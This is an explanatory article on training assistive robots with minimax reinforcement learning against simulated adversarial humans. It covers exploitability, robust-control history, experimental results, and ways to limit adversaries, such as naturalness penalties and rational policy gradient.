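# Training robots against simulated adversarial humans: the minimax method, its convergence and its computing cost

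## The game between a robot and a worst-case human

Robots that help people dress, wash or eat work in contact with someone whose movements nobody can fully predict. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, studied a small version of this problem in a physics simulator. A person sits in a chair that carries a robot arm, and has an itch on the forearm or the upper arm. The robot has to find the spot, which only the person knows, and keep useful contact with it for 25 ticks of the simulator. It loses points for touching the rest of the body. The robots trained with one simulated human and succeeded with that partner almost every time. When the researchers searched for other ways a human might move, they found many that made the robots fail, some of them not far from the movements used in training. One of the researchers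 also put on a virtual-reality headset and tried manually to make two of the robots fail. Extending an arm was enough to send one of them into an unstable spin.

Newer and much larger robot policies have related trouble. On *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark of human-robot collaboration, three current policies followed the prescribed order of steps almost perfectly but rarely completed the task when a person intruded on it. On *HARP-Bench* (2026), which puts moving people around a robot's workspace, the general-purpose policy π0 emptied a bin without a collision in 21% of trials with a person nearby and in 16% when the person interrupted. The gap is small and both rates are low, so interruption can't be the whole problem.

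In minimax training, the robot practises with a simulated human that learns to make it fail, rather than with a single cooperative partner. The robot learns to cope with that human, the human then looks for a new weakness, and the cycle repeats. The aim is a robot that can handle the worst human behaviour its designer allows, and therefore anything milder.

### Policies, rewards and the worst case

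A *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The *reward* is a number that the simulator returns at every step, higher for progress on the task and lower for things like unwanted contact. *Reinforcement learning* trains the policy by trial and error. The policy acts, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely. A simulated human can also be a policy, with its own observations and actions.

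A robot trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed simulated human will, if the learning goes well, reach a *best response*, the policy that does best against that one human. The itch-scratching robots were roughly best responses. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that freezing one player in a board or card game turns it into an ordinary single-player problem, which standard algorithms can handle. The robot can also be frozen while the simulated human is trained with a reward for every point the robot loses, which produces an *adversarial human*. The robot's *worst-case reward* is what it still earns against the strongest adversary allowed.

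Write J(π_R, π_H) for the expected total reward when robot policy π_R meets human policy π_H. *Minimax training* then looks for the robot policy that attains

$$\max_{\pi_R \in \Pi_R} \; \min_{\pi_H \in \Pi_H} \; J(\pi_R, \pi_H).$$

For each robot policy, the inner part of the expression finds the human policy that does the robot the most harm. The outer part then selects the robot policy that keeps the most reward in spite of that human. Π_R is the set of policies the robot can learn, and Π_H is the set of human policies the designer allows. The choice of Π_H strongly affects the result. The human's reward here is −J, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes this a *zero-sum game*.

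Call the value of the whole expression V*. The *exploitability* of a particular robot policy is how far it falls short:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_R) = V^* - \min_{\pi_H \in \Pi_H} J(\pi_R, \pi_H).$$

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for four-legged robots that play a touchdown game against each other and against a person. Zero exploitability means that no other policy has a better worst case, but the robot may still play badly, since V* itself may be low. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find, so they suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find it.

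A more practical difficulty is that nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly for a neural network in a physics simulator. Training yields only the best adversary it finds, and the true minimum can be lower but not higher. A *weak adversary*, one that has missed the robot's real weaknesses, makes the robot look more robust than it is. In Leduc poker, a toy card game small enough to solve exactly, the neural-network opponent of Timbers and colleagues recovered about 86% of the exact exploitability figure against a policy that played at random. For robots in contact with people, there is no exact figure to compare with.

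### A game of bracing and pushing

An invented example with two actions on each side shows what the maximum and the minimum do. A robot steadies a person and can brace left or right. The person can push left or right. The entries are the robot's success rates.

| | Human pushes left | Human pushes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot braces left** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Robot braces right** | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Suppose first that the robot trains with a human who always pushes left. Its best response is to brace left every time, which gives a success rate of 0.9. If someone then pushes right, the rate drops to 0.2, much as in the itch-scratching example.

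If the robot commits to an action first and the human then picks the most harmful push, the robot's success rate is 0.2 when it braces left and 0.4 when it braces right, so the best it can guarantee is 0.4. If the robot sees the push before it braces, it can achieve 0.9 against a left push and 0.8 against a right one, so it can guarantee 0.8. The guarantee doubles only because the order of the choices changes. *Minimax Iterative Dynamic Game* (Ogunmolu, Gans and Summers, 2017) makes the same observation about a robot controller and a disturbance, where whichever side knows the other's choice can pick a more favourable outcome.

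The robot has another option, which is to randomize. Let it brace left with probability p. Its success rate is then

- against a left push: 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p
- against a right push: 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

One rises with p and the other falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet. That happens at p = 4/11, where both equal 32/55, or about 0.58. Even a human who knows p can't hold the robot below 32/55. The robot can't guarantee itself more, because a human who pushes left with probability 6/11 holds it to 32/55 whichever way it braces. So when both sides can randomize, it doesn't matter who announces their probabilities first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every zero-sum game with finitely many actions.

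Randomizing helps the robot only if the human can't see which side it chose before pushing. Suppose the robot still braces left 4/11 of the time, but the human watches the arm settle first. The human then pushes right against a left brace and left against a right one, and the success rate is (4/11)(0.2) + (7/11)(0.4), about 0.33. That is worse than the 0.4 the robot gets by always bracing right. Real robot arms are slow and in plain view, so a person may be able to do this. The designer has to specify what the simulated human observes, and when, before the minimum in the objective is well defined.

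For the version with hidden coins, V* is 32/55, so always bracing right has an exploitability of about 0.18 and always bracing left about 0.38. Average success can rank policies differently from worst-case success. If pushes come from both sides equally often, always bracing right succeeds 60% of the time and the 4/11 mixture only 58%, so a robot trained on such random pushes (a crude form of domain randomization) would learn to brace right, despite its lower worst-case success. The mixture lowers average success by two points and raises worst-case success by eighteen, which looks like a good trade here, though a real task may not offer one as favourable. The two sides can't easily reach the mixture by taking turns, because if each keeps switching to the best single action against the other's last move, they cycle through the four pairs of actions forever.

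Robot training replaces the four cells with long sequences of continuous movements. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, and Wu and colleagues both rely on results that extend the equality of the two orders to many-step games. Those results hold only under certain conditions, and some zero-sum games with infinitely many actions have no value. The many-step games in both papers also let each player see the full state of the world, but in the itch task the robot doesn't know where the itch is. The max–min objective still makes sense without the equality, but a designer shouldn't assume that the order of commitment stops mattering.

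### From robust control to learned adversaries

Control engineers used this kind of min-max game before deep learning. They always work with an imperfect model of their machine, and the branch called robust control treats the model's errors as an outside disturbance. In its H-infinity form, the engineer imagines an opponent who chooses the worst possible disturbance, and designs the controller that keeps the resulting error small relative to the disturbance's size.

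*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2000) applied the minimax approach to learned policies. It trained an "actor" that controlled a pendulum together with a "disturber" that applied the worst input it could find, with a penalty for the force it used. The resulting robust controller and an ordinary one both learned to swing up a 1 kg pendulum. When the researchers raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction thirtyfold, only the robust controller could still swing it up. On the original pendulum, however, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings. Two years later, *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (Morimoto and Atkeson, 2002) applied a minimax criterion to a simulated two-legged walker, which stayed up under disturbances that the standard controllers could not handle.

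Pinto and colleagues credited Morimoto and Doya with the formulation and made it work with deep networks on harder simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running half-cheetah. The adversary is a second neural network that applies forces at chosen points, such as the hopper's foot. The robot and the adversary train in alternation, starting with the robot, and each stays fixed while the other trains.

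The adversary often learned sensible tactics. In a task where a cart balances a pole, it pushed a tilting pole further in the direction of the tilt. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed along with the motion, because a push the other way would have helped the cart slow down and steady itself. Random noise would be this well timed only by chance. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) compared learned and random disturbances directly, applying them to the joints of a robot hand as it turned an object. Over most of the range of strengths, a learned disturbance cut the reward clearly more than random noise of the same size.

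*Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, departs from the strictly zero-sum game by giving the attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures. Its reasoning is that a purely zero-sum attacker may stop improving and leave the robot overfitted to a weak opponent.

### When the adversary is a person

The adversary in Pinto et al. is a force with no body. They set its strength with a single number, the largest force it may apply, and recommend giving it "super-powers", such as the ability to change the floor's friction in the middle of a run. A human adversary has to act through a body, with arms that have limited reach, joints that bend only so far, and movements that take time. The size of a disturbance is also a poor guide to whether training should include it. He et al. argue that a robot may fail under a tiny, carefully chosen change to a person's movements that no person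 would ever make, yet cope with a large but ordinary change.

A zero-sum game describes the human's goals well in the touchdown game of Wu and colleagues, where the human opponent is trying to beat the robot. In the itch task, the person and the robot share one reward. To get a fully adversarial human, the designer flips the sign of that reward, which produces a person who works against their own relief. If the brace-and-push table had a third column in which the human walks away, with a success rate of zero for either brace, every robot policy would have a worst-case reward of zero. V* would then be zero and every policy would have zero exploitability, so the objective would no longer distinguish careful policies from useless ones. This problem, called *self-sabotage*, is a large part of why designers limit what the adversary may do.

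A shared task may still need an adversary. Czempin and Gleave, in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), expect policies from cooperative settings to be easier to exploit than policies from zero-sum games, because a cooperative policy may depend on its partner's good behaviour. They give this as a reason for studying zero-sum games and don't test it, but it is consistent with the results for the itch-scratching robots, whose near-perfect record depended on a partner who always moved in the expected way.

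Most people who want an itch scratched hold their arm in one of a few ways, and a helpful robot should make use of that. But the minimum in the objective ignores how likely a movement is, so one that a person makes once in a thousand sessions counts as much as one they make every day. That weighting is probably right if the rare movement ends with the robot striking someone's head, but if the result is only a slower scratch, it is hard to justify making the robot worse at the everyday case. He et al. address this by penalizing the adversary for moving unlike a reference human. By varying the penalty, they obtain a range of simulated people, from nearly ordinary to openly hostile.

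## Choosing who plays the adversary and building the simulated human

The adversary can be a disturbance force, a second robot, a real person, or a learned policy that controls a simulated human body. The simulated human takes the most work to build, but it can move roughly like a person and still train against the robot as often as a disturbance force can.

### Forces and second robots

An adversarial force, as in the hopper and cart-pole experiments, needs only a point to act on and a size limit. It can expose weaknesses in the robot's balance or grip, but not in how the robot responds to the sight of a person. In *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), the simulator used for the itch task, the robot's inputs include the positions of the person's wrist, elbow and shoulder, which an adversarial force can't vary. The robot that started spinning when a researcher extended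 an arm was probably reacting to positions it had rarely met in training.

A second robot playing the adversary makes real contact with real objects. Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) used a two-armed Baxter robot in *Supervision via Competition*, a year before their paper on force adversaries. One arm learned to pick objects off a table from a camera image, and an adversary then tried to dislodge the object. The first adversary shook the gripping arm, choosing from 15 actions that combined five hand orientations with three directions of shaking. The second used the other arm to grab the object and pull, choosing from 36 actions that combined nine places to grab with four angles.

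The grasping network and the adversary network were the same kind of image network. The grasping network's training target was 0 for a failed grasp and 1 − α·q for a successful one, where q is the adversary network's estimate of its best chance of dislodging the object and α sets how much weight q gets. A successful grasp could therefore still receive a low target if q was high.

The gripping arm was too strong for the adversaries, so the researchers cut its grip from 35 to 7 newtons during training. Even then, the shaking adversary dislodged only about 500 of 2,400 successful grasps. In tests, the robot tried to grasp ten unfamiliar objects ten times each. With the weak grip, a baseline network trained on 56,000 grasps without an adversary succeeded 47% of the time. Training against the shaking adversary gave success rates of 43%, 52% and 58% after successive rounds, and two more rounds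 against the snatching arm raised this to 65%. The adversarial training used slightly less data in total than the baseline. With full grip, rubber fingertips and a finer search of the image, the success rates were 68% without an adversary, 80% after shaking and 82% after snatching.

The last two points come from a single toy turtle, which the robot picked up six times instead of four. Results also got worse for one object, a hand tool that the baseline lifted ten times out of ten and both adversarially trained networks lifted only six times. Still, Pinto and colleagues show that using a second arm as an adversary can work better than using it to double the rate of ordinary practice. Their adversary can only test a robot with a few kinds of shakes and pulls on an object, so a robot that must cope with a person's elbow needs a different adversary.

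### Real people as adversaries

A person can look at a grasp and guess how it will fail. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, tested how useful this is with 25 participants and a simulated Baxter arm. When the arm managed to grasp an object, the participant used the keyboard to pull the object up, down, left, right, inwards or outwards. The researchers fixed the force of the pull for each object so that it would break an unstable grasp but not a stable one.

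The robot's reward was

$$r = R^R - \alpha R^H,$$

where R^R is 1 if the robot grasps the object and R^H is 1 if the person then pulls it free. A failed grasp earns 0, a grasp that holds earns 1, and a grasp that the person breaks earns 1 − α. The robot only learns how this one pull turned out, whereas the grasping network in the two-armed experiment got an estimate covering all the adversary's options.

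Each participant worked with one object, in a fixed orientation, for 45 grasp attempts, which took about ten minutes. The experimenter told them to make the robot fail as often as possible but did not tell them it was learning from them. Two other robots trained on each object, one with a simulated adversary that learned which pulls worked and one alone. Every trained robot then made 50 test grasps, each followed by a pull in a random direction. The table gives the percentage of grasps that succeeded before and after the pull. The first column of results averages the five participants who worked with each object.

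| Object | Human adversary | Simulated adversary | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 67 / 40 | 60 / 38 | 14 / 4 |
| T-shape | 64 / 47 | 76 / 54 | 52 / 34 |
| Half-nut | 40 / 36 | 42 / 38 | 40 / 36 |
| Round nut | 72 / 46 | 54 / 50 | 80 / 40 |
| Stick | 93 / 67 | 64 / 54 | 50 / 18 |

Robots trained with a person did significantly better than robots trained alone, both before the pull (p = 0.001) and after it (p < 0.001). But the gain depended heavily on the object, so Duan and colleagues advise caution with the overall test. The bottle and the stick are easy to lift with a poor grasp, so training alone gave the robot little incentive to find a better one. The nuts have curved sides that hold well, and the robot found these without help. On the half-nut, robots trained with any of the five participants had exactly the same success rates as robots trained alone.

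The researchers had also expected people to do better than the simulated adversary. They found no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the two did equally well.

Each object had five runs with a person but only one with the simulated adversary, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference in favour of either. Almost any pull would free a badly held bottle, but a badly held stick came loose only when pulled along its length. The simulated adversary wasted many attempts on other directions, and people did best relative to it on the stick. The random test pulls also often miss the direction that matters, so these success rates measure robustness to a typical pull rather than worst-case reward.

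Some participants were good adversaries. One pulled the stick outwards until the robot could resist, then pulled it right until the robot could resist that too. Another began varying the pulls more and more, but none of the later ones worked. This person had started helping the robot by giving up a pull it had trouble resisting, explaining that "after some time I didn't apply that perturbation again." A designer who recruits people as adversaries has to check what they did.

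In a harder test, one of the researchers played the adversary for 200 grasps while the object, its position and its orientation changed at random. The robot trained this way grasped successfully 52% of the time before a random pull and 34% after it. The rates were 28% and 22% for a robot trained with the simulated adversary, also for 200 grasps. This is one run with one expert, but it fits the idea that people are most useful when attempts are scarce.

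Given many more attempts, a learned adversary can overtake a human expert, because it can keep searching after the expert has run out of time or ideas. He and colleagues compared their learned adversaries with the researcher in the virtual-reality headset and with eight newcomers who were simply being helped. For movements that looked equally natural, the learned adversaries lowered the robot's reward further than the people did.

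### Giving the simulated human a body

The simulated body determines which movements the adversary can choose from, and therefore most of Π_H. Erickson and colleagues provide a male and a female model of median size and weight, each with 40 controllable joints. A human policy controls only ten arm joints or four head joints. Ten times a second, it outputs small changes to their angles, and the simulator's motors move the joints toward the new angles.

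How far a shoulder can turn depends on the position of the rest of the arm, so separate limits on each joint aren't enough. *Assistive Gym* therefore includes a neural network, trained on recordings of human movement, that classifies whole arm poses as possible or impossible. If a pose is impossible, the simulator returns the arm to its last valid pose. Errors in these limits matter far more in minimax training than in ordinary training, because an adversary will approach the limits whenever the robot does badly there, while a cooperative human may rarely come near them.

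The simulated human's strength also needs limits. The moving humans in *Assistive Gym* are just strong enough to lift their arms and head against gravity. The simulator can also weaken a person by multiplying every joint's maximum torque by a number between 0.25 and 1, or reduce each joint's range of motion by up to half. To simulate a tremor, it shifts the joints' target angles back and forth by up to 20 degrees at every step. It picks one of these impairments at random for each new person.

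A designer could instead let the adversary pick the impairment, but would then have to set the lower limit carefully. Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, trained a robot to pull a hospital gown onto people with between 10% and 60% of normal arm strength. They left out zero because the robot wasn't meant to move a limp arm. An adversary that could choose zero strength would do so every time, which would again be self-sabotage.

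The simulated human also needs observations. In the dressing task, it receives its own joint angles, touch, information about the garment, and a list of numbers describing its impairment, which the robot doesn't see and has to infer. It also receives the positions of all the robot's joints, which would make it the human who watches the arm settle before pushing in the brace-and-push game. Giving it these positions is reasonable when the robot is in plain view, though a real person sees the arm with some delay and can't see it at all when it is behind their head.

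Contact forces enter through the reward. Clegg and colleagues first reused a reward designed for a person dressing alone, and the robot learned to shove the human and stretch the gown against their neck. They then added a penalty based on f_max, the largest force on the person's body at that moment:

$$r_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\big(w_{scale}(f_{max} - w_{mid})\big)\right].$$

The penalty is close to 0 for a light touch and approaches −1 for a hard one. w_mid sets the halfway point and w_scale sets the steepness. When the researchers trained the robot from scratch with a strong force penalty, it never succeeded. It held the gown just out of reach, where no contact could occur. Training with a weak penalty first and a strong one afterwards worked much better. The share of attempts with a peak force under 50 newtons rose from 9% to 95% for a fully able person, but only from 33% to 65%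 for people with weak muscles.

This reward was written for two cooperating partners, and flipping its sign to make an adversary would create bad incentives. One term rewards the human for staying near a resting posture, so the flipped version would reward the human for contorting itself, whether or not that hindered the robot. The force penalty would become a reward for ramming an arm into the robot, and a robot trained against that might go back to holding the gown out of reach. The designer should remove the terms that concern only the human's posture before flipping the sign, and decide how far the robot is responsible for collisions that the human causes.

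### A cooperative human to start from

An adversary trained from nothing has no notion of how a person being dressed or washed normally moves. Researchers therefore often begin with a cooperative human and train it together with the robot:

$$\max_{\theta_H,\, \theta_R} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)\Big].$$

Here θ_H and θ_R are the parameters of the two networks, s_t is the state of the simulated world, and a^H_t and a^R_t are the two partners' actions. In the minimax version, the human minimizes the objective instead of maximizing it. With the joint version, Clegg and colleagues reached 100% success at dressing one arm of a fully able person. When dressing both arms, they succeeded 100% of the time with the right arm and 96% with the left.

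Erickson and colleagues applied the same approach to more tasks. For itch scratching, the best robot's success rate rose from 54% with a human who held still to 68% with this approach. The rate rose from 24% to 81% for bed bathing and from 26% to 89% for dressing. Part of the gain came from the human helping. In the itch task, for example, the simulated person learned to rotate their arm so that the robot could reach the underside.

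Joint training also has a drawback, because the simulated human learns whatever suits its particular robot, and the reward doesn't require it to move like a real person. He and colleagues trained several pairs that differed only in their random seed, and the humans ended up moving differently. They then froze one of these humans, trained a new robot to assist it, and used recordings of that pair as the reference for natural movement when training the adversary. They acknowledge that their measure of naturalness is only as good as the synthetic human behind it.

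### Motion priors from recorded people

A more recent approach uses recordings of real people. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) simulate a person whom a robot helps out of a chair or lifts and carries. The simulated body has 31 degrees of freedom and moves according to the simulator's physics, so it can slump, lean on the robot or fail to get up.

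The researchers used a motion-capture system to record six people, with twelve demonstrations for each task. For standing up, a second person used two sticks to represent the robot's arms. A network called a discriminator learned to tell recorded movement from simulated movement, one step at a time. The simulated human earns a style reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score for how much a step looks like a recording. The method is called an *adversarial motion prior* because the human policy competes with the discriminator. The simulated human cooperates with the robot.

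Training also uses a goal reward and a diversity reward. The goal reward is for progress, such as raising the head and keeping the feet on the ground. For the diversity reward, the human policy receives a short random code at the start of each attempt, and another network predicts the code from the movement. The reward is higher when the prediction is correct, which encourages the policy to stand up in visibly different ways for different codes.

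Removing the motion prior made the simulated human's movements much less realistic. The full method scored 0.384 for realism on a discriminator test, while the versions without the prior scored 0.003 or less and produced contorted postures that satisfied the goal reward. Adding the diversity reward to the prior roughly tripled the variation in joint angles, from 0.030 to 0.091 radians.

Ban and colleagues also checked that their simulated person needed help, because otherwise the robot could get credit when the person stood up alone. They reran 60 successful attempts and stopped the robot's lift partway, after it had raised the person by 15 centimetres on average. In all 60 reruns, the person failed to stand up.

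To turn this human into an adversary, a designer could replace the goal reward with the robot's losses and keep the style reward. The discriminator's input includes the human's body but not the robot, so it would still rate an ordinary standing movement as realistic at the wrong moment. That might make a useful adversary, since real people do get up too early. But the recordings show people accepting help, so the discriminator would rate panicking or pulling away as unnatural, even though real patients sometimes do both.

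### What a wrong body does to the later steps

A body model can let the simulated human do more or less than a real person could, and the two errors have different consequences. In the brace-and-push game, a robot that braces left succeeds against a right push 20% of the time. Suppose that figure applies to a strong person, and that it is 70% against a weaker person, with everything else unchanged. The robot's best mixture against the weaker person is to brace left two-thirds of the time, which guarantees a success rate of about 73%.

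If the designer models a strong person and the real one is weak, the robot braces left 4/11 of the time, as before. It is still guaranteed 0.58, but it could have had 0.15 more. If the designer models a weak person and the real one is strong, the robot's worst case is 0.73 in simulation but 0.40 in reality. Neither training the adversary longer nor measuring worst-case reward or exploitability in the same simulator will reveal this error, because the model doesn't include the harmful push.

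The available evidence suggests that such errors are common. Clegg and colleagues trained human and robot policies for a fully able person, then tested them with the simulated person impaired. Success at dressing one arm fell from 100% to 53% with weak muscles and to 57% with a stiff elbow, while involuntary arm movements made no difference. Some of the loss may come from the human policy, which had not been trained with a weak arm either.

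Body shape is another source of error. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to generate simulated people of varied shapes and postures from a written description of the task. Robots trained on these scenes completed about 90% of attempts in simulation and about 80% with twelve real participants. The gap can't be attributed to the body model alone, because the cameras and robot hardware also differed. Ban and colleagues first tested their simulation-trained robot on a manikin, and the robot's arms often stopped short of the height needed to help someone stand. They retrained it on about six minutes of real demonstrations before testing it with one able-bodied person.

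Virtual reality offers an earlier check. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) had eight people interact with simulated assistive robots through a headset. Robots trained with the original body models performed poorly, but those trained with revised models, which matched the participants more closely, did significantly better. It makes sense to run such a test before training any adversary, because correcting the body later changes Π_H, and the adversaries and robot policies trained on the old body must then be retrained.

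## Limiting what the adversary may do

Even with a perfect body model, the adversary can behave in ways that no patient would. For example, it can keep an arm behind its back for the whole session, so no robot can wash that arm. Designers therefore also limit the adversary's behaviour. They can cap its movements, penalize unnatural ones, require its behaviour to make sense with at least one partner, or let it choose only from partners that a learned model can produce.

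Snatching an arm away is a useful test of all these limits. A good limit should allow a person to do this when a robot washing the arm presses on a sore shoulder, because real people do it and the robot can respond well by letting go and pressing less hard afterwards. The limit should also exclude a person who snatches the arm away whenever the robot comes near, because training against that person teaches the robot nothing about washing.

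### Why reversing the reward fails

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains self-sabotage with a small cooperative game. One player, the victim, stands for the robot and picks A or B. The other player picks C, D or E, and both receive the same reward. The payoffs below reproduce the game's important features.

| | C | D | E |
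|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A helpful partner plays C against the victim's A and D against its B. An adversary with the reversed reward plays E, which gives the victim −1 whatever it does, so the victim has nothing to learn from. Lauffer and colleagues define self-sabotage as behaviour that goes against the agent's own incentive in the underlying game. E fits that definition because the adversary's reward in that game is also −1.

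The same thing happened in the researchers' larger games. In STORM, a grid game, two agents collect red and green coins, meet, and both earn a point if their coins match. A victim put through plain adversarial training ended with a reward of 0.0. It also scored 0.0 afterwards against adversaries that the researchers had kept from sabotaging, so it had learned nothing. A plain adversary was no use for testing either, because it collected no coins and every victim scored zero against it, however good the victim was.

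In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, some agents learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. The training method had rewarded them for doing badly with unfamiliar partners. Overcooked is a grid game without physics, but a simulated patient with a reversed reward has the same incentive to refuse to cooperate.

### Bounds on movement and force

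The simplest limit is a cap on size. For a simulated human that outputs changes to its joint angles, the allowed set is

$$\Pi_H = \{\pi_H : |\Delta q_{j,t}| \le \varepsilon_j \ \text{for every joint } j \text{ and step } t\},$$

where Δq_{j,t} is the change at joint j in step t and ε_j is that joint's cap. For an adversary that applies a force f_t, the condition is ‖f_t‖ ≤ F_max.

In *Assistive Gym*, the human acts ten times a second, so a cap of 5 degrees per step limits a joint to 50 degrees per second. Suppose a person in pain bends their elbow by 60 degrees in a quarter of a second. That takes 24 degrees per step, which the cap prevents. Raising the cap to 24 degrees would allow this movement, but it would also let the adversary thrash at that speed throughout the simulation. Even with the higher cap, the simulator's standard humans could hardly pull free of a robot's grip, because their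 arms are weak.

Upper limits on a simulated person's movements don't prevent that person from refusing to cooperate. Someone who never moves satisfies every such limit, and so does someone who slowly lowers an arm out of reach. Size limits therefore work better for disturbance forces than for simulated people, because a force of zero does the robot no harm, whereas a person who does nothing can stop the task altogether.

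Robust control has also used larger sets. As He and colleagues describe, some researchers allow a person's full forward reachable set, meaning every position the person could physically reach in the time available. Others keep only the movements that are likely enough under a model of human behaviour. The full set contains the jerk but also every kind of refusal, so it is more useful for keeping a robot from hitting someone than for teaching it to finish a task.

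A designer could set the caps for each joint from recordings of people, then test them by freezing the adversary and training a new robot against it alone. If that robot can't do the task, either the caps are too loose or the adversary has learned to refuse. For the pain case, a small allowance of fast movement seems better than one high cap. The designer might allow the adversary three steps per session above 5 degrees and none above 24, which is enough for one jerk but not for constant thrashing.

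### Naturalness and the frontier

He and colleagues limit how unlike a person the adversary moves, whatever the size of the movement. Their method, RIGID, starts from a reference human policy π_0 and looks for the human who does the robot the most harm while staying close to it:

$$\min_{\pi_H} J(\pi_R, \pi_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \delta.$$

D is a divergence, which is zero when two policies produce the same movements and grows as they differ. It isn't obvious what δ should be for a person with an itch. RIGID therefore moves the condition into the objective and tries many values of a weight λ:

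$$\tilde{\pi}_H(\lambda) = \arg\max_{\pi_H} \big[-J(\pi_R, \pi_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_0)\big].$$

At λ = 0 the adversary can do anything its body allows. As λ grows, it comes to resemble the reference human.

The divergence between two neural networks is hard to compute directly, so a discriminator estimates it from samples. It gives each sample of movement τ a score d(τ) and learns by minimizing

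$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_H}\big[(d(\tau) - 1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\big[(d(\tau) + 1)^2\big],$$

which pushes the adversary's movements toward a score of 1 and the reference movements toward −1. If p_H and p_0 are the probabilities of a movement under the two policies, the ideal score is

$$d^*(\tau) = \frac{p_H(\tau) - p_0(\tau)}{p_H(\tau) + p_0(\tau)}.$$

A movement that both humans make equally often scores 0. The score is 0.96 for a movement that makes up half of the adversary's behaviour and 1% of the reference's, and 1 for a movement that never occurs in the reference. The divergence is the average of d² over the adversary's movements.

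For the itch-scratching robots, the training went as follows.

1. The researchers recorded 40 interactions between the reference human and its robot, each 100 steps long, for about ten minutes of data in total.
2. They fixed a value of λ, froze the robot and started a new adversarial human.
3. The human interacted with the robot, and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, updated its policy once on the combined objective.
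4. The discriminator took one learning step on the new movements and the recorded ones.
5. The last two steps alternated for 120 iterations, after which the researchers scored the human.

Discriminators are hard to train, and one that learns to spot the adversary too early gives the human policy little guidance. To prevent this, the researchers added noise to the joint readings, scaled to how much each joint normally moves, and faded it out over training. They also weighted the reference data four times as heavily as the adversary's data.

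Each trained human policy gets two scores. Naturalness is the share of its samples that the discriminator classifies as reference movement. Adversarialness is the robot's loss of reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A human policy lies on the *natural-adversarial frontier* if no other policy found scores at least as high on both and higher on one.

The sweep starts with values of λ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 10. As λ rises, the human's behaviour often changes abruptly and its naturalness jumps. RIGID finds the largest jump and places the next values of λ between the two values on either side of it. Three passes with three random seeds took 54 training runs for each frontier, a considerable amount of computation. For the ordinary robots, the runs revealed many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, the range where failures should worry a designer most.

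With an ideal discriminator that scores whole movements, λ is the largest penalty the adversary can receive for a movement the reference human never makes, because the squared score can't exceed 1. So the adversary will snatch its arm away whenever doing so reduces the robot's reward by more than λ. This rule is sensible if the jerk is rare in the recordings because they are short. It works less well for separating the jerk from constant refusal, since refusal may reduce the reward just as much and its penalty is also at most λ.

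The discriminator in RIGID scores each moment separately, with no memory of earlier ones. It can detect that an arm is moving unusually fast, but not whether the movement followed a painful touch a second earlier. He et al. acknowledge that it therefore mostly detects odd states and misses odd timing. It might score a person who freezes in an ordinary posture for the whole session as natural.

Another difficulty is that the naturalness score for the itch task depends on the robot's pose and the contact forces as well as velocities. When the robot reacts badly to an ordinary human movement, its own strange pose could lower the human's score and make some of the failures the designer most wants to find look unnatural.

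The choice of measure also changes which failures the search finds. He and colleagues repeated the search with a statistical distance between sets of movements in place of the discriminator. This version did worse in some cases but found failures that the discriminator version had missed, so using both may be better than tuning either. For a new task, they recommend first testing the two extremes of λ. With λ at zero, the adversary should make the robot fail, and with λ very large, it should reproduce the reference human. If either test fails, the training is at fault and results at intermediate values won't mean much.

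Designers still have to use judgement to choose a point on the frontier. To retrain a robot, He and colleagues hand-picked the most harmful simulated humans with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and used them in 15% of its practice. For the pain case, a designer would do better to get recordings that contain some flinching, because without them a λ low enough to allow the jerk would also allow many other movements.

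### Behaviour that makes sense with some partner

Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational in a weak sense. Its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that its partner could have. In the notation used here, the adversary solves

$$\min_{\pi_H} J(\pi_R, \pi_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_H \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_R) \ \text{for some } \pi'_R,$$

where BR(π'_R) is the set of best responses to the imagined robot π'_R. In the matrix game, E is never a best response, so the condition removes it. If the victim always plays A, the adversary now plays D, which would be the right reply to B. The victim gets 0 but can improve by playing B more often. The only stable outcome is for the victim to play A and B equally often, which guarantees it 0.5 against any rational partner. In a zero-sum game the condition changes nothing, because harming the opponent is already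 the rational thing to do.

A neural network can't easily check this condition during training, so the algorithm, rational policy gradient, instead adds a third policy called the *manipulator*. The simulated human practises with the manipulator, which plays an imaginary robot, and learns to do well with it rather than to harm anyone. The manipulator learns to teach the human habits that work badly with the real robot.

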